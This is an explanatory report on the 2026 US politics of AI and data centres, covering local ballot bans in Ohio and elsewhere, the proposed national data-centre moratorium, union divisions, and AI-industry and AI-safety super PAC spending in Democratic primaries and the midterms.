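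The city had a real case for the project. WHIO-TV's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua* quotes a city statement calling it a "monumental win" that would bring $1 billion of investment, more than 1,000 construction jobs and then 100 permanent jobs paying an average of $100,000. The permanent jobs would pay $10 million a year in total, a lot for a town of Piqua's size. Officials elsewhere have similar reasons. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) quotes Ted Neitzke, a mayor who loses sleep over having no development to pay for schools and roads, not over the data centre.

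A local group, Save Piqua, collected enough signatures to force a vote on banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts at their peak, about what 20,000 American homes use on average. It also collected enough to force a vote on recalling three of the five commissioners, including the mayor. Kimbe Lange, a member of the group, said in WHIO-TV's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026) that as many Democrats as Republicans had come to sign.

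On 3 November 2026 the ban passed with 67 per cent of the vote, and more than 70 per cent voted to remove the commissioners. One voter, Marty Pollock, said of the project in WVXU's *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (2026), "It kind of felt like it was done sneakily." Three weeks later the reshaped commission unanimously chose one of its remaining members, Paul Simmons, as mayor, according to WHIO-TV's *New Piqua commissioners, mayor sworn in after recent recalls* (2026). Simmons had told WYSO after the vote that residents who spoke at commission meetings had been "ignored, made fun of, treated horribly".

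Meta may still get its data centre. WHIO-TV's *Changes coming to Piqua after elections* (2026) reports that after the vote the city said it was unclear whether the ban applied to a project already under way, and that residents will vote on another amendment to the same part of the charter on 2 February 2027. Three politicians certainly lost their jobs because of the campaign, but Meta may have lost only the $8 million.

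Secrecy is probably the easiest of the residents' complaints to fix. In September the governors of Maryland and Virginia both moved to end non-disclosure agreements between state agencies and developers, according to *Maryland Joins Virginia in Tightening Data Center Rules With New Accountability Framework* (Krishnan, 2026). But Piqua's agreement was with the city, so a rule for state agencies wouldn't have applied. An Ohio legislator has proposed banning such agreements for villages, townships and counties, which would also leave out Piqua.

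### The moratorium bill

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to use the fight over data centres to win laws on AI itself. Their bill of March 2026 would ban building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States. The Senate text covers sites of any size that companies use to develop or run AI "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts with the densely packed or liquid-cooled equipment that AI chips tend to need.

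Construction could start again only after Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies;
- communities can refuse a data centre, and those that accept one get union jobs.

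One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

Some of the conditions are close to impossible to meet. A data centre on a grid that burns gas can hardly avoid adding to climate change, and nobody knows which policies would prevent AI from displacing workers. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium whether or not the conditions had been met, so the conditions work better as a list of demands than as a legal test.

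The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. At first the ban would probably cover every country, since the United States doesn't have such laws itself.

*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors, and by then the sponsors' case for it had changed slightly. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. The June announcement from Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaced that phrase with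 "long-term economic and social stability". She spoke of "existential harm" in both announcements, so the change may be a matter of tone, but fears for humanity's future were evidently not essential to promoting the bill in the House.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium the same day without mentioning such fears. His speech, published as *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026), was about diesel fumes, water, noise and above all electricity. He said that households and other customers on the mid-Atlantic grid had paid more than $9 billion in a year for the power that data centres need. He wanted the moratorium to last until the country could stop data centres from damaging its air and water or raising its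 power bills.

Pallone and Sanders therefore want the same halt but would end it at different times. If the companies built and paid for their own clean power plants, Pallone's reasons would mostly disappear. Sanders would still be waiting for the government to approve AI products before release.

### Maine, New York and Oregon

Maine came close to enacting the first statewide moratorium on data centres. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill, L.D. 307, to freeze permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while a council studied the subject. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it even though she thought a moratorium "appropriate". Her only objection, according to her veto letter (Maine governor's office, 2026), was that the legislature had refused to exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023. The developers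 had promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted the project.

Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, whose father had worked at the mill, doubted the promises. She said in the debate that some of the project's permits were for an earlier scheme that wasn't a data centre (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills wrote that the town had worked on the project for two years, but Sachs said town officials had heard of it only after she introduced her bill.

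The House voted 72–65 to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The state Senate voted 20–11 to sustain it (Kail, *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*). Mills then created a similar council by executive order, without the freeze. An exemption would have saved the bill, but most states have towns like Jay, and a moratorium that exempted all of them wouldn't stop many data centres.

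In May, New York Governor Kathy Hochul said she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but in July she ordered one. It lasts a year and applies to data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) describes how she made it central to her re-election campaign. The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to a stricter bill that the legislature passed in June. The group calls the moratorium "pretty moderate", so it probably isn't a serious obstacle to these companies' plans.

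Environmental groups have pushed for longer halts. In September about 100 people gathered at Oregon's capitol to demand a three-year pause on new data centres. The organisers included Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and Oregon Rural Action, so the rally raised farmers' concerns as well as conservationists'. Governor Tina Kotek came to the rally but announced only a pause until July 2027 on deals involving state land. Her office said she had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).

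### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026 about forty communities voted directly on data centres, and only one sided with the industry. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counted 41 measures, 40 of which went against data centres. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives a total of 45. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a count of 47, with 44 against the industry, one for it and two undecided. The trackers compiled their lists while results were still coming in and don't seem to have agreed on what to include, but no count shows more than one win for the industry.

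Measures were on the ballot in ten states, and voters in nine of them approved restrictions: California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin. The industry's win was in the tenth, North Dakota, where Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people, turned down a measure that would only have required public hearings before the approval of very large industrial projects. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is therefore wrong about North Dakota, and not all the measures were bans.

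Ohio accounted for 21 of the 44 successful restrictions on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). WOWO refers to 18 Ohio communities. Both figures are right, because Wilmington voted on four separate pieces of land. Neither includes the recalls of Piqua's commissioners and Urbana's mayor.

Eleven of the 21 Ohio measures were bans, but only three of the bans covered data centres of every size. The other ten measures ranged from caps on electricity use to paperwork. The examples below come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

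| Place | What people voted on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | Ban on all data centres | 76% for |
| Urbana | Ban above 7.5 megawatts | 77% for |
| Oregon (a city in Ohio) | Ban above 25 megawatts | 61% for |
| Grove City | Citywide vote on any very large development | 54.6% for |
| Perry | Developers who want tax breaks must post a bond to back their promises | 87% for |
| Sprigg | Zoning review for "higher-impact development" | 53% for |
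| Monroeville | Advisory question on allowing data centres | 87% against |

Kansas voters approved one of the strictest measures anywhere, a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it.

These results overstate how much Americans in general dislike data centres. In many of these towns, residents had organised because a project was coming or seemed likely, so opposition there was stronger than average. Ohio's eleven bans passed with an average of 73 per cent of the vote, but an Ohio Northern University poll that FOX 2 cites found 55 per cent of the state's adults opposed to data centres in their own communities. Majority opposition is still surprising, given how much local tax the industry offers to pay.

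The votes will mostly affect future projects. WVXU expects projects that already have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. The property company Thor Equities sued Urbana in June over earlier restrictions on its data centre there and has offered the city $50 million to settle. WYSO reports that the city could owe more than $100 million in damages if it continues to fight the suit and loses.

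Conserve Ohio, the volunteer group that helped draft ten of the local measures, wants a statewide vote in 2027 on a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. It had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. Ohio requires signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast for governor, so high turnout in the election that delivered the group's local victories raised the number it needs from 413,387 to about 459,000. In WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026), the organiser Austin Baurichter calls governor-elect Amy Acton's plan for a "conditional" moratorium "political doublespeak". Baurichter would happily give up some internet access if no one ever started building another data centre.

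### Unions that build data centres and unions that fear them

Unions are divided over data centres because some of their members build them. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance that represents more than 3 million workers, has been one of the industry's most vocal supporters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. Officials quoted by Fortune (2026) estimate that data centres provide at least 40 per cent of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of one electricians' branch around Washington.

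Two days after Pallone's speech, he received a letter from Mark McManus (2026), who leads the plumbers and pipefitters' union. McManus called a moratorium "knee-jerk" and accused Pallone of "pandering to extreme activists". He wrote that the union works on more than 90 per cent of the country's data centres and has more than 1,000 members in Pallone's district. He did accept the need for "meaningful guardrails" on AI.

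Even a short halt would hurt these workers. A data centre like Piqua's employs about 1,000 people during three to five years of construction and 100 afterwards, so construction unions need a steady supply of new sites. AI itself is a more distant threat to them because it can't yet do physical work such as pipefitting.

Unions have often got their way. Their opposition helped defeat data-centre bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania in 2026, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The building trades do support rules about who does the work and on what terms. In January their alliance, NABTU (2026), endorsed a Senate bill that would set labour standards for data-centre construction.

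Unions whose members work in classrooms and offices see more to lose. The university professors' union, AAUP, supports the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium and rejects what it calls "the false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology". This position is easier for AAUP to take because its members don't depend on construction. The bill promises union jobs at any data centre built after the moratorium, but those jobs won't give plumbers an income while it lasts.

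At the August convention of the public employees' union AFSCME, one resolution, *Data Centers* (2026), dealt with the strain on water supplies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) raised a separate complaint that greener data centres would not resolve, accusing officials of using AI as an excuse to cut services and outsource public jobs.

The unions of drivers, actors and teachers have focused on AI itself rather than on data centres. The Teamsters, whose drivers could lose work to self-driving lorries, fought the 2025 ban on state AI laws. SAG-AFTRA, whose members' faces and voices AI can copy, signed the Pro-Human declaration. So did the American Federation of Teachers, which in 2025 had announced an academy to train teachers in AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. A union can reasonably want AI regulated and its members trained to use it, but the academy gives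 the teachers' union a financial tie to companies it wants the government to regulate, much as construction contracts do for the plumbers' union.

The AFL-CIO, the federation to which many of these unions belong, has tried to keep them together by focusing on how employers use AI. About half a dozen leaders of its member unions stood with Sanders in April when he called for the moratorium, Bloomberg Law reports. But at the federation's June convention, Chrissy Lynch, the head of its Massachusetts branch, and others made clear they did not support it. Lynch still wanted more than Governor Newsom's order on AI in California, which she dismissed as "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

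The sheet-metal and transport workers' union SMART (2026) has members with conflicting interests in AI. Its sheet-metal workers build data centres, while the union opposes the use of AI for surveillance and exploitation, including on the railways where other members work. Such a union can fully support limits on AI at work, but supporting a halt to construction would mean telling some members to give up their wages for the sake of others.

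### Whether stopping a data centre slows dangerous AI

Few of the people who voted in November were thinking about superintelligence. Sandy Bahr, who directs a Sierra Club chapter, told Mickle that no one had called her a "doomer" before. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the campaign in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI in general. Mickle also met Jack and Cathryn Gardner, who founded a Boise branch of PauseAI, a group that does want to halt AI development. They had ten volunteers and 500 signatures. Conserve Ohio has collected about 300 times as many signatures, in a state with about 50 times Boise's population.

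A data centre ban could slow AI even if its supporters only wanted a quiet neighbourhood. A single refusal rarely will, because the developer can build elsewhere. In March 2026 Governor Kotek stopped a data centre on prison land in Salem, and its developers then submitted plans for a privately owned site. Companies have more than 200 projects planned or under construction in Ohio alone. Delays would begin to matter only if refusals became common enough to make sites scarce.

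Construction might then move abroad. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) points to Google's plan to spend $15 billion on data centres in Malaysia and to Elon Musk's talk of putting them in space. Large companies build in many countries anyway, so local opposition may not be the reason for Google's plan. But American regulators would find a data centre in Malaysia harder to inspect than one in Ohio. The export ban in Sanders's bill is meant to prevent such moves, and it would probably work in countries that depend on American chips. It would do less to stop construction in China, which makes its own chips.

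The size limits in the local measures are also badly suited to preventing dangerous AI. Ten thousand chips could pass the training threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill within weeks. With their cooling, they would draw about 15 megawatts, and Piqua's ban would allow a data centre of that size. Today's leading models take much more computing power, so a national cap at 25 megawatts would make them harder to train, though companies could link several small sites. Even the federal moratorium would leave every existing data centre running, so a company short of capacity could serve fewer customers and use the chips to train its next model.

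A local ban also won't necessarily protect residents from higher electricity bills, because power grids are regional. The mid-Atlantic grid whose costs Pallone complained about also serves most of Ohio. If Piqua turns away a data centre and the next county accepts it, Piqua still shares a grid with it. The town does avoid the noise and keep its water, which are good reasons to vote no.

Campaigners who care about AI itself have a better argument than the effect of any one site: citizens have no vote on whether a company trains a new model, but they can refuse the building it needs. In his office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Sanders said in February that the environment was not the only concern behind the moratorium. His office presents the bill as a way to slow AI and "give democracy a chance to catch up". On this view, it matters little that a building is a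 crude target, because the aim is to make the companies and Congress negotiate.

So far the companies have mainly offered money and promises of better conduct. Meta gave Piqua fire engines, and Thor offered Urbana $50 million. After the November votes the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge on transparency, community investment and the strain on power and water. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, admitted in WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* that companies need to build trust before building. None of these offers would make a model safer, which isn't surprising, since the towns mostly asked about water, noise and bills, and a city council couldn't enforce a promise about superintelligence.

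Opponents of a moratorium raise objections that don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. Cato defends the right of local communities to reject data centres but thinks Sanders is wrong to infer that building them should be forbidden nationwide. In Jay, for example, a statewide freeze would have overruled the local governments that wanted the project. Sanders would let communities decide only after the moratorium had ended. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone can reply that the risk would not fall only on the residents of Jay, but someone who objects only to the noise can't make that argument.

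Advocates of growth think a halt would harm the country. The Washington Examiner's *A data center moratorium would undermine America’s future* argues that it would destroy construction jobs and give foreign competitors an advantage. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centres with supporting 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, though that figure includes construction workers, and business groups have an interest in a high number. Cato adds that a shortage of computing power would hurt small companies more than large ones. If so, a moratorium could strengthen the billionaires whom Sanders wants to restrain, because they already own the data centres that would keep running.

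Pallone will probably have the most say over what concessions the campaign wins. With a Democratic majority from January, he is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), he was already using the threat of a moratorium in July to win limits on the industry. The companies could offer to pay for their own electricity in exchange for being allowed to keep building, which would suit the plumbers and many of the residents. Sanders would then have to ask Congress for controls on AI after its members had settled the complaint that most of their voters had raised.

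## AI money in two Democratic primaries: North Carolina and New York, 2026

Since late 2025, Democrats have argued over whether to fight the AI industry or bargain with it, as Pallone hopes to do. People who own or work for AI companies spent heavily on two primaries where this argument came up. In North Carolina, a group that campaigns for AI safety helped an incumbent beat a challenger backed by Bernie Sanders. In New York, a candidate who had written a state AI safety law lost, although his supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents there by more than two to one.

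### Jeffries's commission and Hochul's rewrite

In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, announced a commission on AI co-chaired by Ted Lieu of California, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. A month later 11 organisations, including the Revolving Door Project and the Center for Digital Democracy, complained to Jeffries that the co-chairs had deep ties to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Gottheimer was the easiest to criticise because he held more than $40 million in Microsoft stock, by Heer's count in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (2025).

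Lieu told Axios that the commission wanted a federal standard, and asked whether the industry would rather have rules from 17 states or from Congress. This didn't really answer the complaint, because a federal standard can be strict or can mainly serve to preempt state laws.

The two sides also disagreed about what would win elections. Heer sees AI as a wedge issue that could win working-class voters back from Trump, and points to Georgia, where Democrats won two seats on the state's utility regulator with 60 per cent of the vote in November 2025 after attacking "sweetheart deals" for technology companies. A House Democratic staffer replied, in effect, that simply condemning data centres could make the party look as one-sided as the Republicans. Some Democrats also feared losing more of their Silicon Valley donors.

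New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, faced the same choice over the RAISE Act, whose lead sponsor was the state assemblyman Alex Bores. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after rewriting it. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Heer cites a report that technology interests favoured the new wording and had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the fundraisers led to the changes.

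The cut in the fines may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was about $45 billion a year, so $3 million was 35 minutes of sales and $30 million was less than six hours. Most of the act's effect probably comes from requiring companies to disclose information.

### The networks

Leading the Future, the Tech Right's network, launched in August 2025. Its donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. The network says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). It was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to spend more than $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, whose defeat other politicians noticed.

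The network gives money to one affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The same donors can support a Trump loyalist in one district and a liberal in the next without the two appearing in the same committee's adverts. The adverts often don't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes two that the industry paid for. One quoted Trump's praise of a Utah Republican, and the other praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI donors want a uniform message in both parties and that their spending "will certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress.

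Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up the AI safety network Public First. It wants binding rules for AI companies and controls on chip exports, and it opposes preemption. Its three super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and one also called Public First. The nonprofit above them, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.7 million, including $15.4 million directly from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

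Neither network is very transparent. Leading the Future names its main donors, but the Campaign Legal Center (2026) has accused the group's two affiliates of hiding whom they pay by routing nearly all their spending through shell companies. Outsiders can mostly see how Public First's money is spent, but not who originally gave it.

The AI Populists, who want the industry's support to hurt any candidate who takes it, arrived later and with less money. Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026, draws on AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the AAUP. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy, according to Gage. It saved its attacks for the general election.

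### Foushee against Allam

Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner who had lost to Foushee in 2022, challenged her again in North Carolina's fourth district. The district is so Democratic that the primary on 3 March effectively decided who would go to Congress. Hundreds of residents, angry about a data centre planned near Apex, had signed an open letter asking the candidates to refuse AI money. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Allam had agreed by 20 February and Foushee had not. Sanders came to Durham to campaign for Allam, who supports his data-centre moratorium.

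Within days Jobs and Democracy was buying adverts for Foushee. By Transformer's count of the filings, it spent $1.62 million, about three times what her campaign had raised by mid-February. Foushee won by 49.2 per cent to 48.2, a margin of roughly 1,200 votes. "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress," Allam wrote in her concession, quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

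With a margin that small, $1.62 million could easily have decided the race, but so could several other factors. Foushee was the incumbent. Article One, a committee tied to a donor to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, spent $600,000 on her behalf, according to TAG24's *Nida Allam sends warning to Democratic Party*. Allam also had outside help from progressive groups such as Justice Democrats.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran three days before the vote. According to The Intercept (2026), Allam's last advert tied Foushee to the war through Anthropic, whose model Claude the US military had reportedly used in the strikes. The AI money may therefore have lost Foushee some votes as well as winning her some.

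Why an AI safety group wanted to beat Allam is harder to explain. Both candidates favoured regulating AI. Neither supported the Apex data centre, though Foushee thought local leaders should decide, while Allam wanted a national halt. According to a statement in Briefly's *Showdown over datacenter politics at heart of North Carolina primary*, Jobs and Democracy exists to elect leaders who have been "on the front lines" of protecting people from unregulated AI. Justice Democrats' *Don’t let an AI super PAC buy this election* gives a less flattering reason: Foushee sat on the commission that would shape AI policy and wouldn't join her constituents in opposing the data centre.

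Foushee's seat on the commission is probably the best explanation, and it fits either motive, because both supporters of an AI safety law and a company that wants friends in Congress would like a grateful co-chair. But Allam gave no sign that she would vote against such a law. The safety network may have won Foushee's goodwill but angered people on the left who would have supported much of its programme.

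### Bores against Lasher

Bores ran for the retiring Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat on a much more detailed AI platform than either North Carolina candidate. He wanted independent safety tests for the most advanced models and emergency plans, including a possible kill switch. Leading the Future made him its first target. Its adverts attacked him for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir's co-founder helps fund the network. Bores says he left the company over its work on immigration enforcement.

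Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the network had spent $1.1 million against him by February, and that Jobs and Democracy replied with its first $450,000. Much more spending followed. The figures below for Think Big and Jobs and Democracy come from election filings, those for Guardrails Alliance from an itemised list in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026), and the rest from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

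| Committee or donor | Where the money came from | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | The Public First network | For Bores | $13.1–15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | For Bores | $2.5 million |
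| Guardrails Alliance | AI workers and teachers' unions | For Bores | $285,000 |
| Michael Bloomberg | The former mayor's own fortune | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

The range for Jobs and Democracy comes from different counts of the same filings. Transformer's tracker lists $15.03 million, while *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts both networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which leaves about $13.1 million for Jobs and Democracy. The most likely reason is double counting, since Citation Needed's list has several pairs of entries with the same date, amount and purpose. The PAC's treasurer also told regulators that the filing software had kept a refunded advert in the accounts, and promised to report future spending on time (Jobs and Democracy PAC, *Response to Request for Additional Information*, 2026).

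Lasher won by 39 per cent to 35 with most of the votes counted. Outside groups spent $19 million to $21 million for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher. Bloomberg, whose money had nothing to do with AI, supplied more than half of that $18 million. The table therefore doesn't support the later claim in Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that Big Tech's money had "buried" Bores.

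Lasher had other advantages. He was Nadler's protégé and Hochul's former policy director, and both endorsed him. City & State New York (2026) reported that he also raised a larger share of his money in the district than any of his rivals, and that only 12 per cent of Bores's donations came from there. Bores's spokeswoman answered that he was raising money from ordinary Americans wherever he could, because "the worst people in America" were spending $10 million against him.

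The attacks may have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he was polling in single digits before the attacks, which made him nationally known. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10 per cent in November to 31 per cent on the day before the vote, though he might have risen anyway as voters got to know the candidates.

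Spending by Bores's allies had equally unimpressive results. Some polls in May had him ahead, and all had the gap at four points or less. By 10 June, with two weeks to go, Jobs and Democracy had reported spending only $3.94 million on him (Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026)). It then spent at least $9 million more, and he lost by four points. He might have lost by more without the money, but it brought no visible gain.

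### Whether AI safety is a front for Anthropic

Public First's donor list is the best evidence for this accusation. Its super PAC of the same name raised $3.41 million between April and June, and about $3.15 million came from Anthropic employees, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei (Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026)). The super PAC passed nearly all the money to other committees.

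Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million by the time of the primaries. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections. Most journalists had assumed it was paying for election adverts, and neither organization had corrected them, so Public First seemed to have more to spend on federal elections than it did.

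Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift raises the amount that the nonprofit can spend on elections. Campaigning can't be such a nonprofit's main activity, which people usually take to mean that it must stay below half of its spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's that goes to public education therefore allows the nonprofit to spend nearly a dollar from other donors on elections. A $20 million gift would allow nearly $20 million of such spending, well above the $15.4 million that the nonprofit sent to Jobs and Democracy.

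Anthropic said it was giving because "vast resources" had gone to organisations opposed to AI safety and it didn't want to sit on the sidelines, according to Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. Yandle's theory of Baptists and bootleggers suggests ignoring the stated reason and checking who profits from the rules. The RAISE Act's duty to publish safety plans gives Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI and Meta, which had also made public safety commitments. Anthropic has much more to gain from chip export controls, because they keep computing power from its Chinese competitors. Public First's affiliate ran adverts praising a Nebraska senator for supporting these controls, which may still be good policy even if Anthropic benefits.

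North Carolina also looks suspicious, because a data-centre moratorium would cost Anthropic far more than a disclosure rule, and the safety network opposed the candidate who wanted a moratorium. But Lasher supported a national moratorium too, and Bores made a proposal in April that Anthropic's shareholders had reason to dislike. He called for a tax on AI use and on equity in the leading AI companies, to pay workers who lose their jobs. Jobs and Democracy spent most of its money on him after that. A first-term congressman couldn't have passed such a tax, so the risk to Anthropic was small, but a company front could have backed a candidate who posed even less risk.

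The accusation is therefore fairly strong when applied to Public First's finances but weak when applied to the AI safety movement as a whole. By early June, staff of five big technology companies had given about $357,000 directly to Bores's campaign. A little over half came from Anthropic employees, and $57,500 came from employees of OpenAI, whose president was helping to pay for the attacks on Bores (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). Many in the movement also want to ban superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work.

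### Whether the industry buys silence

Bores warned during the campaign that the attacks on him would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and they were probably meant to. He is the only candidate Think Big opposed, and the $8.16 million it spent against him is 43 per cent of its total spending. Leading the Future denies wanting to silence debate. After the primary, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said it supported "a thoughtful and substantive dialogue" and a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

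The industry's $8 million campaign in New York didn't silence anyone. It opposed the RAISE Act's author, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the law. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections, although Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought it was too early to judge. Both networks then spent much less on the general election.

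Deterrence is hard to measure, though, because there is no record of a legislator deciding not to write a bill. The industry can also spend money to win allies, not just to punish opponents. Think Big spent about $10.6 million supporting 16 Democrats, including $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres of New York, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Some of these Democrats may have already agreed with the industry, in which case the money rewarded their views without changing them.

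Foushee says contributions don't influence her work, and after her victory she listed regulating AI among her priorities, along with overturning *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court ruling that made super PACs possible. Allam asked her supporters to press Foushee to back the data-centre moratorium. Foushee's silence on the moratorium would be weak evidence that the AI money influenced her, since she already preferred to leave data centres to local officials before it arrived. A vote for preemption by one of Think Big's 16 Democrats would be stronger evidence of influence if that member had opposed preemption before 2026.

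## The November 2026 midterm elections

Candidates in the general election talked about AI much more openly than the committees that had spent millions on the primaries. Democrats attacked data centres and technology companies in adverts across the country, and on 3 November they won both chambers of Congress. It is hard to tell how much the attacks helped, because Democrats did well almost everywhere and voters had many other reasons to be angry with Trump's party.

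### Bills, jobs and billionaires

Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, put general-election spending on data-centre adverts at $173 million, using figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Democrats spent $140 million of this and Republicans $28 million. AdImpact found no advert that made an openly positive case for data centres.

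Data centres were a new subject in campaign advertising. No Democratic advert had mentioned them between 2020 and 2024, according to a Politico count cited in ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). AdImpact expected advertising spending for the whole election cycle to total $11.6 billion, according to Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* (2026), so data centres still accounted for less than 2 per cent of the total.

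The gap between the parties opened late. From January to August, Republicans spent slightly more on such adverts than Democrats, $22 million to $21 million, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Republicans spent more than half of their money in Georgia. In Florida, their candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, made a promise that a Democrat could also have made, to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". A Republican operative told NPR that the party wasn't commenting publicly because its members disagreed. That disagreement probably explains why Republicans fell so far behind in the autumn, when Democrats could point to Trump's support for the industry.

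The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found adverts on what it calls "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress and governor (*The AI Election*, 2026). Democrats ran them in 125 races and Republicans in 28. The group argues that campaigns test a message before they pay to broadcast it, so this many campaigns are unlikely to have chosen the same one by mistake. The count is decent evidence that the message tested well, although campaigns also copy each other. The search terms the group lists include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not AI itself, so the count measures anger at the industry better than fear of the technology.

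Candidates mostly raised AI through more familiar complaints. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Alaska, blamed Big Tech's data centres for rising bills. An advert in Arizona linked the Republican congressman Eli Crane to Jeff Bezos and handouts for data centres. In North Carolina, Democrats made the industry's campaign money itself an issue by attacking Laurie Buckhout for the support she received from an AI super PAC.

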